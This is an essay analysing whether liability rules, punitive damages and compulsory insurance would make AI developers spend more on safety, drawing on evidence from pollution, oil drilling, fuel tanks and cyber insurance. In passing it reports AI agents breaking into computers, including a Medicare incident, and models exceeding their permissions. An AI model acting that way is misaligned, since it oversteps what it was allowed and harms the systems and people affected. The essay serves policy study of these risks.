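Large developers can afford to pay for the kind of harm that agents have done so far. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, far more than repairing a government website would cost. But the pollution evidence suggests that a company might hand its riskiest experiments to a small contractor. A liability rule would need to hold the developer that commissioned the work responsible. Otherwise, the developer could lower its expected damages without making anything safer.

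Whether others can see accidents matters more for AI than it did for aircraft, because a plane crash is hard to hide. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let medical device manufacturers send some problem reports, 5.8 million in all, to a database that the public could not search. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but that additional hidden reports made no difference. An AI agent's break-in is similarly hidden until it is disclosed, as the Medicare incident was for twelve weeks. Publishing incident reports could therefore strengthen liability without changing the rule on who pays.

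Liability also improves safety only if being safer saves the company money. Under workers' compensation, large employers with good safety records pay lower premiums, but small employers' premiums mostly follow their industry's average, which gives them less reason to improve. The implant suppliers had an even weaker incentive. DuPont won its trials but still lost $40 million, and other suppliers could reduce their risk only by leaving the market. Market-share liability would create a milder version of this problem for AI. Developers' insurance premiums may not reward safety either, because insurers have little experience on which to compare developers.

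The case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers than when they are customers, because customers can do more to protect themselves. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payment system controls some of the risk, as a pilot does when deciding whether to fly at night. The history of workers' compensation also suggests that people take less care when someone else pays. After American states introduced it, mostly in the 1910s, fatal accidents seem to have risen in coal mines, where miners worked largely unsupervised and controlled many of the risks themselves.

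Strangers can take precautions too, but compensation from AI developers would weaken their care less than customers'. An agency that neglected its security because developers would pay for break-ins would still be exposed to ordinary criminals, who would not compensate it.

Judged by these conditions, liability is most promising for break-ins by AI agents, provided that victims learn about them and can recover their costs. Catastrophes mostly don't meet the conditions. Before the first one, nobody can base a price on a developer's record of catastrophes, and the field evidence concerns accidents that happened many times.

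### How could researchers measure the effect on AI developers?

None of these studies measures the effect of liability on an AI developer's safety spending. Galasso and Luo's 2024 paper describes only three earlier empirical studies of liability and innovation, which covered large manufacturers, doctors' malpractice liability and the implant suppliers. Estimates from other industries cannot replace a direct measurement, because a 20% effect on workplace deaths is of little help in predicting how many more tests OpenAI would run before releasing a model.

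The European Union's new product liability rules offer one opportunity to study the effect of liability, because they let individuals, but not businesses, claim for their losses. Researchers could compare what each developer spends on the safety of its consumer chatbots, which the rules affect strongly, with what it spends on the safety of tools such as coding agents, whose failures mostly cost businesses money.

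Suppose that annual safety spending on a consumer chatbot rose from $40 million to $70 million after the rules took effect, while spending on a coding agent rose from $40 million to $55 million. The coding agent's $15 million increase would reflect changes that affected both products, such as public concern about AI. Subtracting it from the chatbot's $30 million increase would leave $15 million as the estimated effect of the rules.

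That figure could miss part of the effect because the same underlying model often serves both products, so safety training prompted by the consumer rules would also benefit the coding agent. Researchers should therefore focus on safety work specific to each product, such as age checks, monitoring and testing before release. They would also need records from before October 2024, when the EU adopted the directive, because developers may have started preparing early or hurried to release models before the rules applied.

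American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide could also raise developers' spending on consumer products at the same time as the European rules. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare developers that earn much of their consumer revenue in Europe with those that earn little there, much as Galasso and Luo compared American and foreign implant makers. If the European rules mattered, the spending gap between consumer and business products should grow more at the developers with more European customers.

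Getting the data would be the hardest part, since developers do not publish comparable safety budgets. Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could collect staff hours, computing time and payments to testers under a common definition and share them with researchers in confidence. The companies have not promised this, so a government would probably have to ask for it.

Researchers would also need to measure whether the models became safer, or they could mistake useless precautions, like unnecessary medical tests, for progress. An independent laboratory could run the same confidential tests on each new release and record how often the model helped with a crime or exceeded its permissions. Researchers should also record which products developers delayed, withdrew or refused to supply to small companies.

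Even a well-designed study could compare only a handful of large developers, so its estimate would be imprecise. It could probably detect a doubling of safety spending but might miss a 10% increase. That would still be useful because, in the worked example, a developer roughly doubles its safety spending when the share of harm it expects to pay for rises from 10% to 20%. Finding no increase after a change of that size would count against the model's assumptions.

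## Could AI developers pay for a very large harm?

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A company that could not pay the full damages a court might award is called judgment-proof. The largest AI developers could probably pay for an accident costing $20 billion. Probably none could pay for one costing $5 trillion, and many small developers could not pay for one costing $1 billion.

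### Why limited assets weaken liability

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. They can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care to avoid the accident than if it would do $30,000 of damage. Limited assets also affect which activities people take on. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

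In the worked example, a developer with only $1 billion to lose in a $10 billion accident would behave as if s were 0.1, spending $35 million on safety instead of $150 million. A developer with $500 million or less to lose would spend nothing.

Negligence can lead to more care than strict liability when a developer expects to pay only part of the damages, but Shavell shows that this advantage disappears if a company has too little to lose. If a court required $150 million of care, a developer with $1 billion to lose would ignore the standard, because spending $35 million on care and risking its assets would cost it $85 million on average.

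Some economists have argued that a company close to bankruptcy might take extra care, since an accident would wipe out any money it had saved by skimping on safety. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replies that the owners would pay themselves that money as dividends before an accident happened. Even without the dividends, the effect would be small in the worked example. The chance of an accident there is never above 10%, so a dollar of safety spending still costs the owners at least 90 cents on average.

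### Companies that arranged to have little to lose

In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted the production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but Alberini and Austin report that the firm was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

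In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this behaviour across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing. They linked the legal changes to a substantial shift in the number of small corporations entering hazardous industries. Diseases caused by dangerous work can take decades to appear, so a small company may have closed before anyone sues it.

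However, the entry of small firms does not prove that large ones were avoiding liability. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that stronger liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay its damages in full. If expected damages rise steeply with a firm's output, a firm's average cost is lowest at a smaller output, and the market has room for more firms.

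Shipowners were more open about their motives. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and some owners prepared to split their fleets into companies with one ship each. A Texan oil trader offered to take over ownership of refiners' oil during the voyage, along with the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the act, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

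The most convincing evidence concerns parent companies and their subsidiaries. Before 1998, some regional federal courts made a parent pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared factories in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with factories in regions where courts already used a narrow test. Many comparisons were between factories with the same parent.

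Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5% to 9% at the factories whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These factories also made 15% to 17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. They did not produce more, so the ruling seems to have increased pollution by reducing care. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most.

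An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, perhaps because environmental regulators could still punish polluters. An AI developer that moved its riskiest experiments into a poorly funded subsidiary might have more freedom, since few rules govern such experiments. But if the parent's own engineers ran the experiments, victims could argue, as in *Bestfoods*, that the parent was responsible for its own conduct.

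### Who could survive a $20 billion judgment?

In 2025, Trout asked whether each leading AI developer could survive a $20 billion court judgment, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The table compares his answers with the situation in late 2026.

| Developer | Trout's answer, using 2025 figures | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes: each had net assets in the hundreds of billions | Yes |
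| Anthropic | Probably not, unless investors provided more money | Probably, if investors stayed confident |
| OpenAI | Uncertain: a $300 billion valuation but heavy losses | Probably, if investors stayed confident |
| xAI | More likely than other start-ups, thanks to Elon Musk's wealth and its own supercomputer | Depends on whether victims could reach SpaceX, its new owner |
| Small start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere | No | Almost certainly not |

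Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would have cost it roughly ten weeks' profit. Musk's fortune gives less assurance that a judgment against one of his companies would be paid, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts.

Anthropic's financial position has changed the most. In 2025 its annualised revenue was about $2 billion and investors valued it at about $60 billion. In November 2026 its updated filing to sell shares to the public showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that rate, $20 billion is less than four months' revenue.

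Anthropic still could not pay such a judgment out of profits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year. An accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of that, but Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It would have to borrow or sell shares. *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* (Particle News) put its valuation at about $965 billion in mid-2026, and at that price it could raise $20 billion by selling only about 2% of the company. But the accident that led to the judgment could also scare off investors.

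The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP roughly $65 billion, and the company survived partly by selling oilfields. Anthropic has less to sell, because it rents much of its computing power and its other main assets are its staff and their knowledge. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of the staff could leave.

Victims might also have to share what was left with Anthropic's suppliers. The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If Anthropic went bankrupt with $30 billion in assets, owing $20 billion to victims and $70 billion to suppliers, and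 all of them ranked equally, each would recover a third of what they were owed. The victims would get less than $7 billion. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid from those assets first.

Trout concludes that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages one owes, is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more. Anthropic's growth supports his conclusion for accidents of that size. But he chose $20 billion because insurers might cover it, not as an estimate of what the worst accidents would cost.

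If a disaster costing $5 trillion destroyed a company worth $965 billion, the company's owners would bear only 19% of the harm. Under the worked example's formula, the company would spend $378 million on safety instead of the ideal $461 million, making the disaster about five times as likely as it would be with ideal spending. The company would still spend a lot because it would have so much to lose.

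### Small developers and published weights

Small developers have much less to lose. Trout put Cohere's annualised revenue at about $100 million in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would have been 200 times that revenue. Investors valued Imbue, another start-up, at about $1 billion, so it would resemble the developer in the worked example that behaves as if s were 0.1.

A government could require developers to have a minimum amount of money before they release a powerful model. Shavell objects that such rules also exclude companies that are willing to pay for the risk they create. He describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude careful operators who could easily afford $100,000. If AI developers had to have $20 billion, only a few very large companies could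 release powerful models.

When a developer publishes its model's weights, a victim may be able to sue the developer, a company that adapted the model, a company that hosts it or the person who used it. If a hospital runs an adapted copy that injures a patient, the patient can sue the hospital and perhaps the company that adapted the model. But if a criminal runs a copy on their own computer, the victim has only the criminal and the developer to sue. The developer might be a small start-up, a group of volunteers or a company in a country where victims cannot collect damages awarded by American courts.

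A developer that publishes its weights cannot add expected damages to the price of a free download or fix the copies that other people already have, so liability would mostly affect the decision to publish. A rich company might keep its weights private while a company with little to lose published anyway. That would resemble the American chemical industry, where small firms may have taken on the riskiest work.

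Courts could instead make other companies, such as investors or cloud providers, pay part of the damages. Shavell expects this to reduce risk only if those companies have money at stake and can influence what the developer does. A cloud provider could refuse to host a dangerous model, but it could not stop people from running copies elsewhere.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for the disasters they risked whenever they cause a smaller accident. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that its developer could not pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. The same weakness also gives the model a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. Since the developer would pay punitive damages only if the smaller accident happened, a court would need to award $1 billion,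 on top of compensation, to make the developer's expected punitive payment $100 million.

American courts do not yet make such awards. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He thinks courts could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so a new law is more likely to succeed. With a law, developers would also know in advance what they might owe, whereas judges can only decide cases as they arrive. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 20 times the compensation.

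The estimate would be contentious too. If the jury thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000, the award would be $10 billion. Many developers could not pay that, even though the award is meant to address their inability to pay damages.

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. If it installed a crude filter that halved the chance of the $50 million accident, its expected punitive damages would fall to $50 million, but the disaster would be just as likely. Weil accepts this risk exists, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of disaster.

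A $1 billion penalty would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents, so Weil's proposal would need strict reporting rules and heavy punishment for hiding them.

### Would the government rescue a developer?

A developer may take more risks if it expects the government to rescue it, a problem that Trout calls "charity hazard". In the worked example, a developer with $2 billion to lose would spend $35 million on safety instead of $69 million if it thought there was a 50% chance that the government would pay its damages and its owners would lose nothing.

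How much a rescue weakens incentives depends on its terms. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, and the existing shareholders lost most of their money. If the owners of AI developers expected the same treatment, a rescue would weaken their incentives much less. Compensating the victims and letting the company fail would not weaken them at all.

Governments have sometimes been more generous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover.

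David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that the federal government would not bail out AI companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That position would be harder to hold after an accident. Because of Anthropic's spending commitments, its collapse would also hurt cloud companies and data centre builders, who would press for a rescue. Still, the government could protect them by helping a rival take over Anthropic's contracts, without saving Anthropic's shareholders.

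### Harms that leave no court

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). These warnings help protect the company from lawsuits by its own shareholders, but they do not give anyone else a legal claim.

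Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a disaster that left survivors might still destroy the legal system. In either case, the developer's share of the harm, s, is zero, however rich the company is and whatever the liability rule. Its executives would still want to avoid the disaster, because they would lose their own lives and fortunes. But a purely self-interested executive would weigh that loss against the rewards of winning the race and ignore everyone else's losses.

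Criminal penalties would not help either if nobody were left to enforce them. Shavell suggests direct safety regulation for companies that could not pay, which would work before the harm occurs. Insurance premiums could also make developers pay beforehand, if insurers could price the risk. Weil's punitive damages would work only if smaller accidents were likely to come first. He concedes that liability is unlikely to be enough to prevent the worst disasters if they would probably arrive without such warnings.

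## Would compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

A law could make developers insure against damages they could not pay themselves, as most countries require drivers to do. The insurer could then lose billions because of a developer's conduct, and could charge an unsafe developer more than a safe one.

But insurance also creates moral hazard, since the developer no longer bears the whole loss. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how well the insurer can tell safe developers from unsafe ones.

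### How much the premium has to fall

In the worked example, a developer with $1 billion to lose spends $35 million on safety and has a 5% chance of causing the accident. If it buys full cover at a flat premium, which stays the same however it behaves, an accident costs it nothing. It therefore spends nothing on safety, and the chance of an accident rises to 10%.

Suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover and limits the developer's damages to that sum, and the insurer can see exactly how safe the developer is. The insurer charges what it expects to pay out, which is $500 million if the developer spends nothing on safety and $50 million if it spends $115 million. The developer spends about $115 million, because each additional million would cut the premium by less than a million. That spending lowers the chance of an accident to 1%.

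Real insurers see less than this. The table shows what happens if the premium falls by only part of what the insurer saves in expected claims.

| Share of the saving that reaches the premium | Safety spending | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $115 million | 1% |
| Half | $80 million | 2% |
| A fifth | $35 million | 5% |
| A tenth or less | $0 | 10% |

If the insurer passes on a fifth of the saving from precautions, the developer is only as careful as it would be without insurance. The results are better if the law does not limit damages. The developer's own $1 billion would then still be at risk once the cover ran out, so it would spend at least $35 million on precautions whatever the insurer did, and about $124 million if the insurer priced the risk perfectly.

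Compulsory insurance does less to make a rich developer careful. A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion in damages already spends the ideal $150 million on precautions, and requiring $5 billion of cover at a flat premium would reduce that spending to $115 million.

Insurers also pay only what their customers legally owe. If an accident caused $10 billion of harm but so few victims could win in court that the developer owed only $1 billion, the insurer would base its premium on the $1 billion. The developer would spend $35 million, as it did before the law. Compulsory insurance therefore helps when the developer is too poor to pay, but not when victims cannot trace the harm or prove their case.

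### Oil wells and petrol stations

Oil and gas drillers can pollute groundwater, and small ones can avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to arrange outside financial backing for their environmental obligations. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares how small and large firms responded. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules afterwards, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. This is what the theory predicts, since large firms could already pay for the damage they caused.

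Only part of the improvement came from better practice. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. An earlier draft of the study estimated that about 6% of producers left immediately. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost output, and the rule ended some expensive production that may have done more harm than good. Firms had to comply when they renewed their licences, but Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports no sign that they shifted their renewal dates to delay compliance.

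Most Texas drillers met the requirement with a surety bond. If the driller defaults, the bond company pays the state, then demands the money back from the driller. The driller still owes everything it owed before, so the bond gives it no reason to take less care, as insurance might. Emerick (2025) explained in *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick*, an exhibit for New Mexico's oil and gas industry, that bond companies aim for no losses, so they examine a firm's finances and may ask for collateral. The Texas results therefore show what happens when an outsider with money at stake decides who may operate, but they are weaker evidence about insurers that absorb the loss.

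Bonds would suit AI poorly. The cost of plugging an oil well is fairly predictable, but a bond company asked to guarantee $5 billion of an AI start-up's damages would want collateral that the start-up did not have. Even in the oil industry, underwriting costs can drive out firms that would otherwise be profitable.

Financial requirements have not stopped American drillers from passing on their liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that owners often sell low-earning wells, especially to firms with lower revenue. The wells produce similar amounts after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. A developer could likewise sell an ageing model to a company with few assets, so any insurance requirement would have to apply to the model's new owner.

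Evidence from petrol stations bears more directly on how insurers should charge. In the late 1980s, new federal rules made owners of underground fuel tanks show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to pay for the leaks. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

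The private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. Another refused to cover a station with bare steel tanks from 1975. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but would save its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money. Many owners replaced or closed their old tanks early.

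*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates that the share of tanks that leaked fell as a result by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. That amounts to over 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years and roughly $400 million saved in cleanup costs.

The economists think it unlikely that private insurance led owners to hide leaks rather than prevent them, even though reporting a leak now raised their premiums. Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its sites each year, owners who concealed a suspected leak risked fines of $11,000 a day, and buyers normally tested the ground before purchasing a station. Michigan also had older tanks than its neighbours and expected more leaks rather than fewer. Still, the estimate rests on one state's change of policy, and something else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could account for part of it.

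The Michigan evidence shows that risk-based premiums work better than a flat fee. It cannot show that insured owners took more care than uninsured owners would have, because the federal rules left nobody uninsured. But uninsured owners would probably have had little incentive to prevent leaks, since cleaning up a bad one could cost more than a station was worth. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther concluded that small firms escaped fines through bankruptcy and ignored safety requirements that regulators struggled to enforce.

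An insurer can learn most of what it needs to know about a fuel tank from its age, material and record of leaks, but nobody has an equally simple list for an AI model.

### Insurers as private regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case that insurers can do a regulator's work. Insurers inspect, set conditions, refuse bad customers, reject claims from those who broke the terms, and leave customers to pay the first part of any loss. Once an insurer has collected the premium, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Car insurers tested how well vehicles survived crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A more recent study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor their driving were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

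Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such successes are less common than they look. Competing insurers can win customers most quickly by charging less and asking fewer questions. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps rivals that don't. Some of what insurers do for their customers is just box-ticking or helps them hide information.

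This last complaint reflects a weakness of liability insurance that fire insurance mostly lacks. A liability insurer can save money either by preventing an accident or by winning the lawsuit, and it will pay for whichever is cheaper. Insurers that cover discrimination claims, for example, mostly teach employers how to avoid being sued. Trout argues that clear and strict liability reduces this problem, because a company that must pay however careful it was gains less from destroying a memo that makes it look careless. In this respect, strict liability and compulsory insurance would work better together than either would alone.

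Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent for AI, since it also covers fast-changing software risks and deliberate attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that it did little for security. Insurers struggled to judge each company's defences, so they based premiums largely on crude facts such as size and industry. After a breach, the lawyers whom insurers hired tended to keep damaging findings out of the record, which made it harder to learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better at rewarding safety in AI.

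Trout answers that cyber insurers at least got the overall level of risk right. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost them about $3 billion, yet American insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's cyber premiums in claims. Insurers also required some precautions, such as a second login step, as a condition of cover. The first point is weaker than it looks, because an insurer can make good profits by charging every customer the same premium, based on the correct average risk, without making anybody more careful. The login requirement is better evidence for Trout, because it changed what companies did even though insurers couldn't price their security precisely.

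### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to determine when insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and would probably gain from a larger market, though it did not fund the research.

He first asks what distorts the industry's decisions, since insurance can only improve decisions that were wrong to begin with. In AI, he finds the largest distortions in decisions about catastrophes that could harm third parties. He blames the race for market share, the neglect of safety research, and the overconfidence of young companies' founders, who underestimate rare disasters. He sees much less to correct in everyday product failures, because customers complain and leave.

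Trout expects insurers to try harder to correct the distortions when they cover a few large companies rather than many small ones, when the law is clear, and when accidents come to light quickly. Asbestos claims, by contrast, arrived decades after the exposure, too late for premiums to influence the companies responsible.

These conditions lead him to compare two kinds of insurance requirement.

| | The version Trout rejects | The version Trout prefers |
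|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Against what | Many harms, with catastrophes open to exclusion | Named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
| How much cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| From whom | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer |

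Many large companies own a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive formally satisfies an insurance law, but the parent still bears the losses and gets no independent assessment of the risk. If the law allowed captives, Trout expects that the richest developers would use them while smaller ones searched for coverage that no insurer sold.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of cover. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they refuse. In such an association, the state would make ordinary insurers share the risk, and developers would pay higher premiums.

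At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, roughly one day's revenue for Anthropic. A flat charge of that size would not slow the company down. The cover would also add little to what it could lose in an accident, because it already has far more than $2 billion at stake. Trout's case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends on the insurer judging the risk better than the developers do.

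In the worked example, a developer that can pay for the whole $10 billion accident but thinks the danger is a tenth of what it really is spends $35 million on safety. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of the harm spends the same amount. If the optimistic developer had to insure the first $2 billion with an insurer that estimated the danger correctly, it would spend about $86 million. If the insurer were equally optimistic, the requirement would not change the developer's safety spending.

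A mutual owned by developers would have the best information, because they could lend it engineers. Its members would also want to restrain one another, since one member's accident would raise everyone's premiums. But they might agree to lenient rules for themselves. Trout concedes in a footnote that an insurer with a monopoly might even resist a safety improvement by one customer, because courts could then expect the same of its other customers. A mutual would also let AI companies write some of their own rules, a practice Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already objected to.

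### What insurers sold in 2026

Without a requirement to insure, insurers have been moving away from covering AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has written three optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and offences such as defamation from a company's general liability policy (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses.

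Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, made such requests. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. LaPorte (2026) reported in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers had won approval for AI exclusions in all 50 states by July. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the approval rate above 80% and describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal".

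Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI don't always do so. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies said nothing about AI. Courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so many businesses probably still have some cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked for them.

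Most reporting on this retreat treats it as bad news, and it is for victims of small companies, but its effect on care is less clear. A policy that unintentionally covers AI accidents, without charging for them, provides full cover at a flat premium. Removing that cover gives a company with assets to lose a reason to be careful about which models it uses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that the retreat could raise safety standards, because businesses will want systems that insurers are willing to cover cheaply. That would require insurers to start covering AI again, with premiums that reward safety.

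A few insurers have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, offered through a start-up called Armilla. Trout's employer tests AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. These products mainly serve businesses that use or sell AI tools, and they cover ordinary failures. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says few businesses have bought such insurance. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the lack of cover.

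Developers have little insurance relative to what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. The full $300 million is 3% of the cost of a $10 billion accident, and in the worked example a developer with a 3% stake spends nothing on safety. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing warns a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

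### Who has proposed making cover compulsory?

The European Parliament came closest to a general insurance requirement. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to insure, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Those sums would have helped an injured person, but they are far too small to influence a large developer's safety budget. The Commission's AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left insurance for a later review.

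In the United States, Gabriel Weil has suggested pairing strict liability with compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models that appear more dangerous. No American law seems to require developers of general-purpose models to insure against harm to third parties. Allen proposes four measures to build an AI insurance market, but his aim is to speed up the adoption of AI. Insurers can help with that by paying claims promptly, even if they don't make anyone safer.

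Self-driving cars are the exception. California makes companies that test them show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. This resembles the version of the mandate that Trout rejects, since the sum is small and a rich company can insure itself. Britain requires ordinary motor insurance. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims when a car driving itself causes an accident, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victims are paid quickly, and the manufacturer faces a claim from an insurer with lawyers and accident data. A similar rule for AI agents would make the deployer's insurer pay first and pursue the developer afterwards, which could raise the share of the harm that developers expect to pay for. It would not help when the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the Medicare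 case.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims. Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. It would wait 200 years, on average, for its first claim. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100, the insurer would probably go ten years without a claim, so that record would be very weak evidence of which figure was right.

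Insurers sometimes price events that have rarely or never happened. They use physical models of hurricanes and network models of cyberattacks, and Trout says insurers of nuclear power stations also have a good record. He finds that insurers cope with dangers they have recognised, even if the odds are uncertain, but fail badly when they have not thought of the danger. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not imagined months of lockdown and lost heavily. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it.

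Insurers can plan for AI agents that break into computers, because such break-ins have happened many times. But few victims make claims, so even frequent break-ins produce little of the data insurers use. And nobody has yet described some of the catastrophes that would justify a $2 billion policy.

Another difficulty is that thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the hospitals' accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and would very rarely pay twice that. If all 1,000 use one model, and a single flaw in it would injure patients at all of them, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but one such year could bankrupt an insurer that had charged fair premiums.

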